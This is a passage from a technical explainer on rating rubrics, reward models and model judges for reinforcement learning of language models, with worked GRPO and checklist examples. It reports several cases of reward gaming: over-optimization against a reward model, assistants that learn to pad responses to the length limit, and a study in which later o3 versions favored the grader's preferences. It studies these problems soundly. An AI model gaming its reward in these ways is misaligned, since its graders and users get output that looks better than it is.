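| Reinforcement learning | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 |

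Each method came first on one test. MT Bench has complex requests with follow-up questions, TruthfulQA tests whether the model can pick true answers, and AlpacaEval has mostly simple requests. Pairs may have helped with TruthfulQA because helpfulness and correctness scores were so similar in this dataset that the more helpful response was usually also the more accurate one. The table is weak evidence for choosing a method because most of the differences are small and GPT-4 judged the responses on MT Bench and AlpacaEval.

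### One step of reinforcement learning

A method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, shows how scores turn into changes in the model. The model writes several responses to one prompt, and each gets a score. The method then calculates each response's *advantage*. *ReMaRL* (2026) gives the formula as:

> advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation + a small constant)

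Suppose the model writes five boiler emails that score 3, 4, 4, 5 and 2. The mean is 3.6 and the standard deviation is 1.02.

| Email | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Score minus mean | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.4 | −1.6 |
| Advantage | −0.59 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.37 | −1.57 |

Training makes emails B, C and D more likely, D most of all, and makes A and E less likely. A limit keeps each step small. With a limit of 20 per cent, for example, a word in email D adds nothing more to the training signal once it is 20 per cent more likely than it was before the step.

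A single score for a whole response is an imprecise signal about any one phrase, because every word in an email gets the same advantage. If D contains one clumsy sentence, training makes that sentence more likely along with the rest, and only training on many other emails can correct this.

If all five emails score 5, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the scores. The same happens if all five score 1. As a model improves and more of its responses score 5, it therefore learns less and less from whole-number scores.

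The calculation also discards the absolute level of each score, which made ratings attractive. Email A scored 3 and has an advantage of −0.59, so training discourages it. If the other four emails had all scored 1, its advantage would have been 2.0.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the gaps between scores. Scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4 give the last email an advantage of −2, and so do scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1. A reward model that predicts decimal scores can make this worse. Predicted scores of 4.90, 4.92, 4.92, 4.94 and 4.88 give almost exactly the advantages in the table, although no rater could tell such emails apart. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, defends the division because it emphasizes differences between responses to the same prompt, which helps when rewards are rare. That reason applies more to mathematics problems that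 a model seldom solves than to five good emails.

### When a harsh rater matters

Suppose a rater who is one point harsher scores the same five emails 2, 3, 3, 4 and 1. The mean falls to 2.6, but each score's distance from the mean stays the same, so the advantages don't change. A rater's constant severity cancels when that rater scores every response to a prompt, as long as the limits of the scale don't cut off any score. It also cancels in a pair if the same rater scored both responses.

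A rater's harshness doesn't cancel out when a reward model learns from many raters' scores. Suppose formal and friendly emails are equally good and deserve a 4, but a harsh rater gives them all a 3. If the harsh rater happened to score three-quarters of the formal emails and a quarter of the friendly ones, the average is 3.25 for formal emails and 3.75 for friendly ones. The reward model will learn that gap as if it were a difference in quality. When the assistant later writes one email of each kind, subtracting the group mean leaves the half-point gap in place.

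Random assignment shrinks such gaps as the data grows, and having each rater score all the responses to a prompt shrinks them faster. Wang and colleagues had HelpSteer2's raters score both responses to a prompt one after the other, though their reason was to help raters keep the two scores in proportion.

### Ratings or comparisons for the reward model

Reward models can learn from comparisons instead of ratings. The usual method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, trains the reward model to score the preferred response higher:

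> loss = −log σ(reward of the preferred response − reward of the rejected response)

This formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change the result, so a response with a reward of 4 on one prompt may be worse than a response with a reward of 2 on another. One model trained with this formula in HelpSteer2-Preference gave rewards from −33.5 to 2.7. A model trained on ratings gives scores roughly within the rubric's range, and a reader can look up what a 3 means in the rubric.

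To find out which kind of data trains the better reward model, Wang and colleagues used ratings and comparisons of the same responses, collected from the same raters, and trained the same starting model on each. (After filtering, raters agreed more closely on the comparisons than on the helpfulness ratings.) They tested the results on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. These are their figures from October 2024:

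| Training data | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five criteria | 92.4 |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring how strong the preference was | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strong preferences counted more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| The same, with a final adjustment | 94.1 |

The best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0, and the best trained from scratch on comparisons scored 92.7. The gap is roughly nine prompts, too few to show that either kind of data is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters less than using all the information in it. Comparisons came close to ratings only when "much better" counted three times as much as "slightly better".

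Combining the two formats helped, but it only brought the score to 93.7. The last 0.4, which brought it to 94.1, came from moving the model's weights further in the direction the second stage of training had moved them. The combined model also learned from twice as many kinds of judgment, so a project on a fixed budget would have to decide whether the second set is worth its cost.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model on the raters' explanations to write out reasons before choosing between two responses. It scored 88.1, which rose to 90.0 when they dropped the explanations.

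### What has replaced RewardBench

In HelpSteer3-Preference (2025), Wang and colleagues say RewardBench is no longer relevant for the strongest reward models, some of which had scored above 95 per cent. They also list flaws in the benchmark. In its mathematics questions, for instance, the right and wrong responses format their answers differently, so a reward model can choose correctly from the layout. For some harder prompts, GPT-4 decided which response was better, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments.

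*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse assistants.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a successor to RewardBench built from new human prompts. Models scored about 20 points lower on it, on average, than on the original. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), it has 1,865 samples, and the reward model usually has to find the best of four responses, so guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time rather than 50. Parts of it are still hard. On following instructions, the best model in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) scored 55.0 and the next best scored 41.9.

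RM-Bench, another replacement, leaves the best models little room to improve. Its hard questions give the worse response an advantage in style, such as greater length. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces results in which the large reward model trained on HelpSteer2, which had scored 92.0 on RewardBench, scores 69.5 on RM-Bench. The best of the newer Skywork models, trained on 40 million pairs, scores 96.0.

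None of this repeats the matched test. HelpSteer3-Preference trained its reward models on comparisons alone, so the evidence for choosing between ratings and comparisons still comes largely from a benchmark that its users have abandoned.

### Reward models for writing

General reward models are also much weaker at judging prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues combined five existing datasets into a set of 4,729 judgments of which of two texts was better written. Experts made the judgments in four of the datasets, and crowd workers made them in the fifth. A Skywork reward model that scored 93 per cent on RewardBench was right 60.5 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was right 40.9 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, largely because it preferred text by models to text by people.

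They then trained reward models on expert edits. Their data came from 1,282 paragraphs by language models that professional writers had revised, with a score from 1 to 10 before and after the revision. An edit is a useful kind of evidence, because the two versions have the same content and differ mainly in how well they are written. The researchers used 1,000 of these samples for training, as scores for single paragraphs, as pairs with the edited version preferred, or as both:

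| Training data | ModernBERT-Large | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 73.4 | 47.9 |
| Pairs only | 67.7 | 57.6 |
| Both | 74.3 | 60.6 |

Training on scores worked better than training on pairs for the smaller model, ModernBERT, but worse for the larger one. Combining the two worked best for both models, as it did in HelpSteer2-Preference. Surprisingly, the much larger model did worse than ModernBERT. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest this may be because they adjusted only a small part of the larger model during training.

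The best reward model's 74.3 per cent is partly due to one easy dataset, in which each pair has one text by a person and one by a model. The reward model scored 99.8 per cent there, but software that only detects AI text scored 100 per cent. On the other four datasets, the reward model averages about 68 per cent. It scored 51 per cent on the crowd workers' judgments, no better than guessing, so it seems to have learned what professional writers like rather than what everyone likes.

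A test with nine professional writers was more encouraging. A model drafted 100 texts, another model produced 20 revisions of each, and the reward model picked the best revision. The writers ranked it against the draft and a randomly chosen revision. The pick had an average rank of 1.58, the random revision 2.09 and the draft 2.26. The writers' preferences matched the reward model's 66 per cent of the time, rising to 72.2 per cent when its scores differed by more than a point. When they differed by half a point or less, an individual writer agreed only 55 per cent of the time. Small differences in reward are therefore close to noise, but calculating advantages can make them large.

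In this test, the reward model only chose among finished texts. Choosing the best of 20 revisions exposes its mistakes far less than thousands of training steps on its scores would.

Since no edited paragraph was as good as the best published prose, Chakrabarty and colleagues later added 100 paragraphs by award-winning authors and 80 from literary magazines to the training data. Instead of using raters, they gave every paragraph by an award winner a 10 and every magazine paragraph a 7.5. The retrained reward model gave other texts by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9. It scored writing by early-2025 language models between 4.8 and 6.6 when the prompt had little detail. The size of that gap depends partly on the choice of 10, because a reward model learns to predict the scores it is trained on.

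### Learning the raters' mistakes

A reward model learns to predict raters' scores, including the points they award for the wrong reasons. If raters miss errors in confident text, as they did in Hosking and colleagues' experiment, the reward model will tend to give confident text higher scores, and the assistant will learn to sound confident.

A bias toward longer responses is easier to measure. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues had reward models choose between a correct response and one with a planted error. When both were short, a model trained on English comparisons preferred the correct response 84.6 per cent of the time. When the wrong response was made longer, this fell to 59.8 per cent. For a model trained on comparisons in other languages, the rate fell only from 84.7 to 78.3 per cent, so the bias depends on the training data, and a project can test for it.

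One proposed remedy is to have raters score verbosity separately. In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues argue that a reward model that predicts verbosity separately can learn to distinguish it from quality. That is plausible, but in the later study, predicting helpfulness alone gave a slightly higher RewardBench score, so the benefit didn't appear there.

Training can also make responses longer, and the reason isn't always clear. When Wang and colleagues trained an assistant against their 94.1 per cent reward model, its average response grew from about 1,730 to 2,200 characters. Its score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts, rose from 55.7 to 85.0. It also did well on a test that corrects for length, which suggests that the extra text was useful. But a version of GPT-4 judged both tests, and it may share some of the raters' bias towards long answers.

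### Exploiting the reward model

A reward model only estimates quality, and training searches for responses that it scores highly. At first these are mostly better responses, but later they are increasingly ones that the reward model overrates, so the reward keeps rising while quality falls. Researchers call this *over-optimization*.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, trace the problem to errors among the best responses. Their argument starts from the model that would maximize the reward minus the β penalty. In that model, each response has this probability:

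> new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

The exponential gives most of the weight to the highest rewards. Suppose rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. After training, the top tenth of responses by reward makes up about 63 per cent of what the model writes, and the lower half makes up less than 1 per cent. Mistakes in scoring the best responses therefore affect the model's output much more than mistakes in scoring bad ones, which it almost never writes.

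Suppose a reward model ranks the better half of responses correctly but the worse half backwards. Strong training still leads to the best response. If the reward model instead ranks the better half backwards, strong training leads to a middling response, no better than the model's average before training. Zhang and colleagues calculate that training with a reward model that ranks only the top 10 per cent of responses correctly can come close to the best possible result.

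Five-point ratings are weakest for the best responses. Raters in Son and colleagues' study agreed least about these, and a scale on which half the emails score 5 cannot rank those emails against each other.

To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on rewards from checklists. GPT-4.1 wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria for each prompt, weighted from 1 to 3, and a smaller model checked which ones a response met. The reward was the weighted share of criteria met. To refine a checklist, they showed GPT-4.1 two strong responses and had it add criteria that distinguished them. For one medical prompt, the two responses were tied until GPT-4.1 added a requirement to mention urgent imaging.

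They compared checklists sharpened with responses from a good model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and from a great one, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also tried four rounds of sharpening, with responses from one great model or from several. The first two columns show how often the trained model beat a strong existing one. The last two show how often the checklist picked the better of two responses, with ties counted as wrong:

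| Checklist | Wins, general prompts | Wins, health prompts | Accuracy, strong responses | Accuracy, weak responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.3% | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and varied pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

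Comparing great responses improved the checklists mainly on strong responses, as the theory predicted. It also delayed over-optimization but did not prevent it. On health prompts, models trained with the original checklists or with one round of sharpening began to get worse after about 60 steps, while those trained with four rounds of varied pairs began to get worse after about 160.

More accurate checklists didn't always train better models. The checklists from varied pairs trained the best model but were slightly less accurate on strong responses than those from four pairs by one model. Human judges would have made the final contests a stronger test, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the checklists and judged the contests. A feature it overrates could have raised both the reward and the win rate.

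The practical lesson for a rating project is to spend more effort on the top of the scale. Raters could score everything once, then compare the responses that got a 5 and note what makes one better than another. The project also needs new ratings as training continues, because the improved model writes responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues describe regular human feedback as the standard but slow and costly remedy for over-optimization.

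A model might also learn to aim at the scoring process itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) trained versions of OpenAI's o3 on documents about what its grader, users and developers preferred. It found that versions from later in reinforcement learning favored the grader's preferences more than earlier versions did.

### Writing that grows uniform

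Even an accurate reward can narrow a model's writing. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a formal or a friendly boiler email, both good, and the reward model gives them 4.6 and 4.4. With β at 0.1, the formula above raises the probability of the formal email to 88 per cent and lowers that of the friendly one to 12. The model would then use a style that many tenants would choose much less often, because of a 0.2 difference that might come from one rater's dislike of "Hi".

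Chakrabarty and colleagues cite studies which found that models reuse sentence patterns more than human writers do, and that readers can recognize models' writing by its vocabulary and formulaic structure. Those studies don't show that ratings cause this. Models also learn from many of the same web pages, and sometimes from each other's responses, so the many river metaphors that *Artificial Hivemind* reports could have several causes.

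A higher β preserves more variety. At 0.5, the formal and friendly emails would end up at about 60 and 40 per cent, while a hostile email with a reward of 2 would still almost disappear. But the model would also favour excellent emails over good ones less strongly. If two emails were equally likely before training, one with a reward of 5 would become only about twice as likely as one with a reward of 4.6, compared with about 55 times as likely when β is 0.1.

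## Giving the rubric to a model judge

In reinforcement learning, a model judge can score the responses in place of a reward model. A project that uses a judge can start before anyone has rated a response, and it can change a level description without training a new reward model. But the judge's scores may not match a careful rater's, and training will favor responses that the judge overrates.

### How a judge arrives at a score

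The instructions contain the prompt, the response and usually the level descriptions. Some projects add a reference answer. For the boiler email, the instructions might begin like this:

> Below are a user's request, a rubric and an email written in reply. First, name the change that would help the user most, or write "none". Then give the score, from 1 to 5, as a single digit on its own line.

A program then finds the digit in the judge's reply. Asking for the reason before the score seems to help. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained a judge on 100,000 responses that GPT-4 had written, along with GPT-4's feedback and scores. Their judge writes feedback and then a score from 1 to 5. Its scores had a correlation of 0.860 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.668 for a version trained to give only the score.

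Whole-number scores hide small differences. Just before the judge writes the digit, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and some providers let developers see the most likely ones. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* uses these probabilities to average over the possible scores. On a five-point scale, the formula is:

> score = (1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + 3 × p₃ + 4 × p₄ + 5 × p₅) ÷ (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅)

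Here p₄, for example, is the probability that the judge writes a 4. The division corrects for any probability that went to text other than a score. Suppose a judge scores two boiler emails:

| | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p₅ | Most likely score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First email | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 4 | 4.1 |
| Second email | 0 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 4 | 3.7 |

Both emails would normally get a 4, but their averages differ. This breaks ties between responses in training, though such small differences may be noise. If the judge writes its reasons first, they may imply one score, which leaves little spread in the scores to average.

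### Bare scores, reference answers and checklists

The simplest design gives the judge the prompt, the response and a scale. A second design adds a reference answer for comparison. A third replaces the overall rating with a checklist of yes-or-no items written for the prompt. The judge decides which items the response meets, and the reward is the weight of those items divided by the total weight, as in *Chasing the Tail*.

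Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a paper from Scale AI, have a language model write at least seven items for each prompt and label each one by importance. Essential items have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a common mistake counts for 0.9. With those weights, a shorter checklist for the boiler email could look like this:

| Item | Weight | Hostile email | Polite email that never mentions the boiler |
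|---|---|---|---|
| Reports the broken boiler | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Asks for a repair | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Has 100 to 140 words | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Is polite and firm | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Invents no facts | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| Gives times for a visit | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.59 | 0.78 |

On a scale from 1 to 5, the hostile email's reward becomes 3.3 and the other email's becomes 4.1. Under the boiler rubric, the hostile email is a 2 and the other is a 1. Adding up the items scores both emails too high and puts them in the wrong order. A project can avoid the worst of these errors by giving no reward when an essential item is missing.

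Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version in which the judge reads the whole checklist and gives one score from 1 to 10. The judge can then give a response a low score for a single serious omission, but nobody can see how it weighed the items.

### The three designs as rewards

To compare the designs, Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini scored them. The researchers then tested the trained models on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts, using the physicians' own checklists.

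| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitation of expert answers, without a judge | 20.4% |
| Bare score | 23.9% |
| Score with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Checklist that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Checklist that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Checklist by physicians | 34.8% |

All three checklist results come from the version in which the judge gives one score for the whole list. Gunjal and colleagues report that this version did better overall than adding up the item scores, and that fixed weights can be brittle.

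The reference answer accounts for much of the improvement. Scoring with a reference answer raised the result by 7.8 points over scoring without one, and turning the reference into a checklist added another 4.2. A checklist written without a reference answer did no better than a plain score with one. Gunjal and colleagues describe even their weakest checklist as significantly better than scoring against a reference, but the difference is 0.3 points.

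Small differences here may be due to chance. A checklist written from a reference answer scores 35.9 per cent in this comparison and 37.2 per cent in another part of the paper, though the design seems to be the same. In that second experiment, removing the importance labels gave 38.8 per cent, so there is no sign that weighting by importance helped.

The test also favored models trained with checklists, because HealthBench grades responses the same way and GPT-4o-mini did the scoring in both training and testing. A separate experiment in science partly addresses this problem by using multiple-choice questions, which have fixed answers. Models trained with checklists did up to 7 per cent better on these than models trained with scores alone.

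The main problem with applying this result to a five-level rubric is that the bare-score judge was not given one. Its instructions explained only that 1 was "very poor" and 10 was "excellent". The experiment therefore shows that a vague request for a score makes a poor reward, but it does not test how a judge with good level descriptions would have done. Gunjal and colleagues also tested a fixed list of four general items, such as being concise and correct, and it did worse than lists written for each prompt. That supports adding a few requirements for each prompt to a general rubric.

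### What the reference answer contributes

Kim and colleagues gave their judge five level descriptions and a reference answer that stood for a 5. They then trained versions without one or the other and measured the correlation with GPT-4's scores:

| Version of the judge | Rubrics seen in training | New rubrics | Responses by other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without level descriptions | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
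| Without the reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

They argue that a judge without a reference answer has to work out a good answer and assess the response at the same time. But GPT-4 had written both the reference answers and the responses used for the first two columns, including a second response worth a 5 for each prompt. A judge could have done well there by noticing which responses resembled the reference. On responses by other models, removing the level descriptions hurt performance about as much as removing the reference.

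Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested much newer judges on 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, and these six configurations then graded every answer three times. The answers accounted for 95.6 per cent of the variation in scores, and the choice of judge for 0.2 per cent. More expensive judges from the same two companies gave nearly the same scores.

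Lin then removed parts of the grading instructions for 12 of the questions:

| What the judge received | Reliability of one judge |
|---|---|
| Official answer, criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Without the official answer, scores also rose by 7.4 per cent of full marks. This suggests that level descriptions were unnecessary for the questions tested, but most of those had answers that a grader could check, in subjects such as chemistry and geography, so the result doesn't carry over to writing. Under all three conditions, the judges' scores for the six essays on each question stayed within 4 per cent of full marks of one another. Either the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart, and Lin had no human scores to show which.

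### Having the judge write its own answer

A project without reference answers can tell the judge to write its own answer before it reads the response, much as a human rater would imagine the ideal one. None of the three studies above tested this, but two of them suggest when it might work.

In Lin's experiment, judges without an official answer still separated good answers from bad ones on a mathematics question and a civics question, which they could solve themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer, the spread of scores without it was only about a third as large. Writing an answer first would therefore probably help a judge that can write a good one, but a judge that can't might end up scoring against a poor draft.

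The checklists that a model wrote without a reference answer closely resemble this method, because the model lists what a good response needs before any scoring begins. They produced a much better assistant than scores alone did (32.0 against 23.9 per cent), but a worse one than checklists based on a reference.

A strong model can write a good draft of the boiler email, but it may then reward emails that sound like its own. Asking it instead to list what the landlord needs to know and what can vary avoids giving it any wording to match.

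### Smaller and cheaper judges

Judging takes a lot of compute during training. One pass through 3,500 prompts with 16 responses each requires 56,000 scores, and a judge that checks eight items separately has to make 448,000 decisions.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, replaced the judge with PrefBERT, a model of only 150 million parameters. They trained it on about 19,000 examples, each with a reference answer, a response and a score from 1 to 5. The model learns to predict this number by squared error:

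> target = (score − 1) ÷ 4

A score of 1 becomes 0, and a score of 5 becomes 1. PrefBERT takes the reference answer and the response as input but not the prompt, so its score can't account for a requirement that the reference doesn't reflect.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model using PrefBERT's predictions as the reward, and trained other models with different rewards. GPT-4 then scored the models' responses from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers scored responses to 150 prompts without knowing which model had written each response.

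| Reward used in training | GPT-4's average | People's average | Words per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| Shared wording with the reference (ROUGE-L) | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| A general reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

GPT-4 rated the last two models equally, but people rated one of them the worst in the table. That model had learned to write until it reached the length limit. People rated the model trained with PrefBERT only slightly higher than the one with no training, and PrefBERT's overall average of 3.36 is doubtful. The paper gives it averages of 3.5 to 3.6 on each of the three sets of prompts, and an overall average can't be lower than all three.

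Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that small judges' internal states contain more information than their written verdicts. They asked a model with 1.7 billion parameters whether responses to science questions met each item on a checklist, and compared its decisions with GPT-4o's. On a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, the model's written verdicts scored 0.443, while a simple classifier that read its internal state scored 0.835.

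Training an assistant with this classifier as the reward raised its checklist score from 0.232 to 0.643. Using an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised the score to 0.594 and took more than ten times as long. The researchers also checked GPT-4o's decisions on 100 responses from a second dataset by hand and agreed with about 91 per cent of them. Most disagreements concerned soft qualities such as clarity, completeness and specificity, which a writing project needs to score.

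### Rubric edits that bring judges closer to people

Changing the rubric can also help. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect* compared the scores of two model judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, with existing human scores for school essays and for responses to detailed instructions. Only the judges saw the edited rubrics. Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when the judge and the people put the responses in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

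Asking about each criterion in a separate request had some of the largest effects. GPT-4o's tau rose from 0.167 when it answered all the yes-or-no questions about a response at once to 0.464 when it answered them in separate requests. Llama improved by a similar amount. When asked everything in a single request, the judges tended to answer "yes" to every question, which resembles a halo effect.

Sample responses and added context helped GPT-4o score the essays. On one essay set, its tau for word choice rose from 0.452 with separate requests alone to 0.554 when the researchers added three scored essays and some background. The same additions lowered Llama's tau from 0.547 to 0.507. Samples may also work better when their scores are explained. Cutting the samples to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement on two essay sets whose samples came with explanations, and raised it slightly on a third whose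 samples had none.

Complex rubrics tended to do worse. GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.437 under a rubric that combined several qualities in each level, but 0.695 and 0.629 under two simpler ones. The three rubrics belonged to different essay sets, so the essays may explain part of the gap. Splitting a rubric into items doesn't always help. For the detailed instructions, GPT-4o agreed with people better on one overall score (0.536) than on the share of items met (0.464).

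These two judges are now old, and their opposite reactions to the same samples suggest a team should test each edit on the judge it plans to use.

### Choosing and combining judges

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, kept the checklists fixed and changed only the judge. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, separately with each of five judges. Its HealthBench score was 0.257 before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the judge.

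This seems to conflict with Lin's finding that the choice of judge hardly matters, but Lin's judges graded finished work and had official answers for most questions. In training, a small difference in how two judges grade can influence thousands of updates.

Liu and colleagues then tried pairs of judges. They averaged over each judge's probabilities, as in the formula above, and gave more weight to a judge whose probabilities were concentrated on one score:

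> weight = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of the judge's five probabilities)

For example, the first email in the earlier table has an average of 4.1 and a variance of 0.49, so the judge's weight is 0.67. If a second judge gives the email an average of 2 with a variance of 0, its weight is 1. The weighted average is then 2.8, compared with 3.05 for a plain average.

The researchers also removed disputed responses from training. When the judges' scores for a response differed by more than 1.2 points, as they do here, the response received its group's average reward, which gave it an advantage of zero.

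| Judges | How the scores were combined | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One judge | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | One judge | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | One judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, without disputed responses | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted average | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Weighted average, without disputed responses | 0.364 |

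Averaging alone never beat the better judge of the pair. Dropping disputed responses did, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. On a subset of the test, dropping 5 per cent of responses raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, while dropping 2 per cent lowered it to 0.273. Dropping 2 per cent seems too small a change to do so much harm, so training runs may vary a good deal by chance. On science questions, the best pair scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that Liu and colleagues acknowledge isn't statistically significant.

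### Judging writing by its requirements

Few writing prompts have an official answer, but many have requirements. *From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used these to test judges without collecting human scores. Each prompt had five requirements, covering content, style, format and length. A model wrote one response to the full prompt and four more to versions with one, two, three or four requirements deleted. A good judge should rank a response lower the more requirements were deleted from its prompt.

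In the results below, 100 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The last column shows how often all five responses were in the right order.

| Judge | Correlation | Whole order correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 85.4 | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 93.6 | 78.7% |
| Best general reward model tested | 82.5 | 45.3% |
| Reward model trained for this task | 94.6 | 78.0% |
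| People | 95.7 | 79.4% |

Ren and colleagues trained their own reward model, which also has 7 billion parameters, on pairs made by deleting requirements, so the test suited it. An assistant trained with this model as the reward improved from 57.0 to 64.4 on WritingBench, a collection of writing tasks. The same assistant reached 62.1 with the small judge as the reward and 61.2 with the general reward model. This order matches the table, which is encouraging, but there are only three data points.

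The method measures whether a judge detects missing requirements. A boiler email that meets all five requirements but is stiff and bureaucratic would still belong at the top. The test is therefore a useful minimum for a judge that will score writing, but a judge that passes may still be unable to tell good prose from bad.

### Repeatable scores that are wrong

A judge can give the same response the same score every time and still be wrong. The two small judges in Tiwari's study usually repeated their scores exactly, but those scores were too high by an average of 23 and 9.5 points on the 100-point scale.

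Several judges can also share an error. GPT-4 would still have given high marks to 710-word responses however many times the ratings were repeated, and another judge with the same bias toward length would have rated them highly too.

Training with a judge that prefers long responses can make the assistant's responses longer. Liu and colleagues cut responses off at about 4,000 characters, and the share that reached this limit rose from 4 per cent before training to 97 per cent after training with one judge. With another judge, a penalty for length cut the average response from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Part of that rise may have come from fewer responses being cut off, since 43 per cent had been cut off without the penalty.

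Judges can also favor their own style, and GPT-4o's preference for model-written text in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study is a warning sign. In Lin's study, the Claude answers were more than twice as long as the GPT answers but earned almost the same marks, and neither model's judges clearly favored their own family. An official answer may keep judges from favoring length or their own style by giving them something definite to look for. The boiler email offers much less protection because the judge also has to score style.

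### Agreement where people disagree

A low correlation with human scores doesn't always mean that the judge is bad. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect* found that, on responses to detailed instructions, judges agreed better with people when all three annotators had given the same score. Those responses may have been easier to judge, and the unanimous scores were also a clearer standard to measure the judges against.

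Human disagreement puts a ceiling on how well any judge can do. Suppose a judge perfectly predicts the average score that a very large group of raters would give. If raters' errors are independent, its correlation with a single rater will be:

> highest expected correlation = √(reliability of one rater)

When one rater's scores have a reliability of 0.48, the maximum correlation a judge can reach with them is 0.69. A correlation of 0.65 is therefore close to the maximum, although it looks mediocre. Averaging the scores of five such raters raises the reliability to 0.82 and the maximum correlation to 0.91.

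### Checking a judge before training on it

The following steps combine the tests above with common practice. Nobody has tested them as a set.

1. Have at least two people score a few hundred responses independently, using the final rubric. Take the responses from the model that the project will train, and set half of them aside for step 7.
2. Give the judge some responses whose scores are beyond dispute. An empty response should get a 1, and so should a boiler email without the boiler. Lin's judges gave empty answers zero marks in all 432 gradings and official answers 99 per cent on average.
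3. Compare the judge with one person at a time, then compare the people with each other on the same responses. Report weighted kappa and the average difference between the judge's scores and theirs. A judge that is always half a point too generous does little harm when training only compares responses to the same prompt, but it would let weak emails through a filter that keeps everything above a cutoff.
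4. Repeat the comparison for responses that people scored 4 or 5, since training will mostly produce good responses and a few terrible ones can inflate kappa.
5. Have the judge score everything again. If its scores move by more than the gaps it is supposed to detect, average several scores or choose another judge.
6. Pad some responses with empty sentences, and have the judge's own model reword others without changing the content. Neither change should raise the score.
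7. Read the largest disagreements and revise the judge's instructions. Then test the revision on the responses set aside in step 1, because it may only have fixed the cases that prompted it.
8. Train for a short time, and have people score responses from before and after without knowing which are which. If the judge's average rises and theirs doesn't, stop and find out what the assistant has learned to do. Check the average length first. Repeat this step as training continues.
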